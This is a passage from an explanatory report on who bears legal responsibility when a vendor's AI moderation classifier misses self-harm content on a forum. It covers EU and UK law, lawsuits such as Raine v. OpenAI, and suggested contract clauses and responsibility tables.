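| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems make written agreements with their suppliers | No, but suppliers must help |

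Under the Digital Services Act, a service that hides a post must normally tell the person who posted it why, and whether it used automated means to decide. Platforms above a certain size must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and can't leave appeals entirely to automated systems. An operator can't honestly report an error rate taken from a vendor's marketing material, and if it measures the rate itself, an unannounced vendor update can make that measurement out of date.

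The Act protects a host from liability for illegal posts it doesn't know about, if it acts quickly once it learns of them. A missed message may therefore leave the forum less exposed to liability than a flagged one that nobody read. The host still has other duties. Larger platforms that minors can use must take proportionate measures to keep them safe, and users can seek compensation if a breach of the Act harms them.

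The Online Safety Act fits the forum case more directly. Services that children are likely to use must have proportionate systems to keep children from seeing content that encourages self-harm. The duty falls on the company that controls who can use the service, here the forum's operator. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. One missed post doesn't prove a breach, because the Act requires proportionate systems, not perfect results. But Reed and colleagues cite an Ofcom review from December 2025 in which many services hadn't clearly identified who was responsible for their risk assessment. Those services would struggle to explain who was supposed to check the classifier.

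Both laws mainly concern material that users share with each other, so they fit less well when a chatbot writes the harmful message in a private conversation. In February 2026, Ofcom said it could investigate illegal AI images on the social network X but not their creation by the standalone Grok service.

DORA is the clearest about outsourcing. Under it, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance when it uses a technology supplier. The contract must cover service levels and help during incidents, among other terms. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also give the firm audit rights and a transition period when it leaves. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 suppliers for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Reed and colleagues expected the UK government to bring major AI providers under its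 similar regime by the end of 2026.

The AI Act's rules on suppliers apply later than planned. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* records that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament (2026). From then, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt.

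A forum's safety classifier is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. Software that prioritises emergency patients also counts as high-risk, so a company that built such a system around a hosted classifier would need an agreement with the vendor. Under Article 25, a customer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties.

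A fifth law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, may matter more to injured people. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if people use it over the internet, and covers defects that arise from updates under the manufacturer's control. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and a contract can't exclude the claim. But no court has yet decided whether a classifier is defective because it missed another person's message. A&O Shearman notes that the UK equivalent, by contrast, generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, though the Law Commission plans to review this.

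### When a flag becomes evidence

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company didn't step in. They also allege that the system gave a score of zero to the last photograph he sent, although the danger was plain. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November. The allegations are unproven, but they show how lawyers can use high scores to suggest that a company knew of a danger and low scores to suggest that its classifier didn't work.

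More lawsuits followed, including one that a Canadian mother filed in the US in June (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three negligence suits that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The October cases are at an early stage, and many of their claims are unrelated to moderation scores.

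In these cases OpenAI supplies the chatbot, and in *Raine* the classifier too, so the court doesn't have to divide responsibility between an operator and an outside vendor. *Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to raising that issue. A job applicant alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when employers used them. In 2024 a US federal judge let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, without deciding whether Workday had discriminated. Mondaq's *AI vendor liability squeeze* cites the case in arguing that liability increasingly rests with the businesses that use AI, although the ruling makes it easier to sue the vendor.

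An operator should decide in advance who reads high classifier scores and how quickly. Leaving scores of 0.9 unread in a log is bad for users and would be very damaging to the operator in court.

### Clauses worth asking for

Customers typically claim against a supplier because an AI tool didn't meet its specification or because the supplier didn't use reasonable care, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. An operator therefore needs some specification to point to. The last column of this table is a rough judgement, since vendors rarely publish what they concede in negotiations:

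| Clause | Purpose | What to ask for | Can a small customer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to retest | 30 days, or the same day for urgent fixes | Rarely in a contract, but it can join the vendor's announcement list |
| Pinned version | Stable thresholds, and a way to rescore a disputed message | A dated version that stays available for six months after its replacement | Yes, if the vendor already offers one to everybody |
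| Incident notice | Time to protect users and meet legal deadlines | 24 hours, including incidents at the vendor's own suppliers | Often for leaks of personal data, though with a vaguer deadline; seldom for a fall in accuracy |
| Audit rights | A check on the vendor's claims | Independent test results, and an inspection after a serious incident | Usually only an existing security report |
| Log access | Proof of which model scored a message | The exact model version and a request number with every result | Only what the service already returns, which it should save |
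| Exit help | Time to move elsewhere | At least six months' notice, export of settings and deletion of data | Usually only the standard notice period |

The notice clause needs careful wording, because many contracts promise notice only of "material" changes. Suppose the contract defined a material change as one that altered the total number of flags by more than 1%. In the earlier example service, a fall in self-harm recall from 90% to 60% would remove 60 of 14,450 daily flags, or about 0.4%. The vendor could quadruple the number of missed self-harm messages without having to tell anyone. A better clause would read something like this:

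> The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, categories or scoring that lowers recall in any category by more than two percentage points on the agreed test set. It will keep the previous version available for 180 days. It may make urgent security changes at once if it gives notice the same day.

A vendor that stores no messages can't later produce the one in dispute, so a log access clause doesn't replace the operator's own records.

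Large customers can also ask for a higher liability cap for personal injury. Financial firms have the most leverage because DORA requires them to obtain several of these terms, and vendors that want their business have to agree. A small forum will probably have to accept the standard contract, choose a vendor that offers pinned versions, and check whether its own insurance covers claims involving AI.

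### Who should have done what

Responsibilities in the forum case divide as follows. Some entries are legal duties, but much of what the vendor should do depends on its contract or its own good practice. The entries on compensation assume English law.

| Company | Prevent | Detect | Report | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Assess the risk to children, as the Online Safety Act requires, and pin the version if it can | Run the reference set and read users' complaints | Tell the vendor; under EU law, tell the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | The girl, if it fell short of reasonable care |
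| Vendor | Test each update by category before release | Monitor recall after release | Tell customers about the update and any fall in recall | Possibly the girl directly; the operator, usually only up to the cap |
| Gateway maker | Pass on scores and version names unchanged | Monitor its own software for faults | Tell operators about those faults | Nobody in this case, because the gateway worked |
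| Base-model developer | Document the model's known weaknesses | Test new versions of the base model | Tell the vendor what has changed | Probably nobody, unless its contract with the vendor says otherwise |
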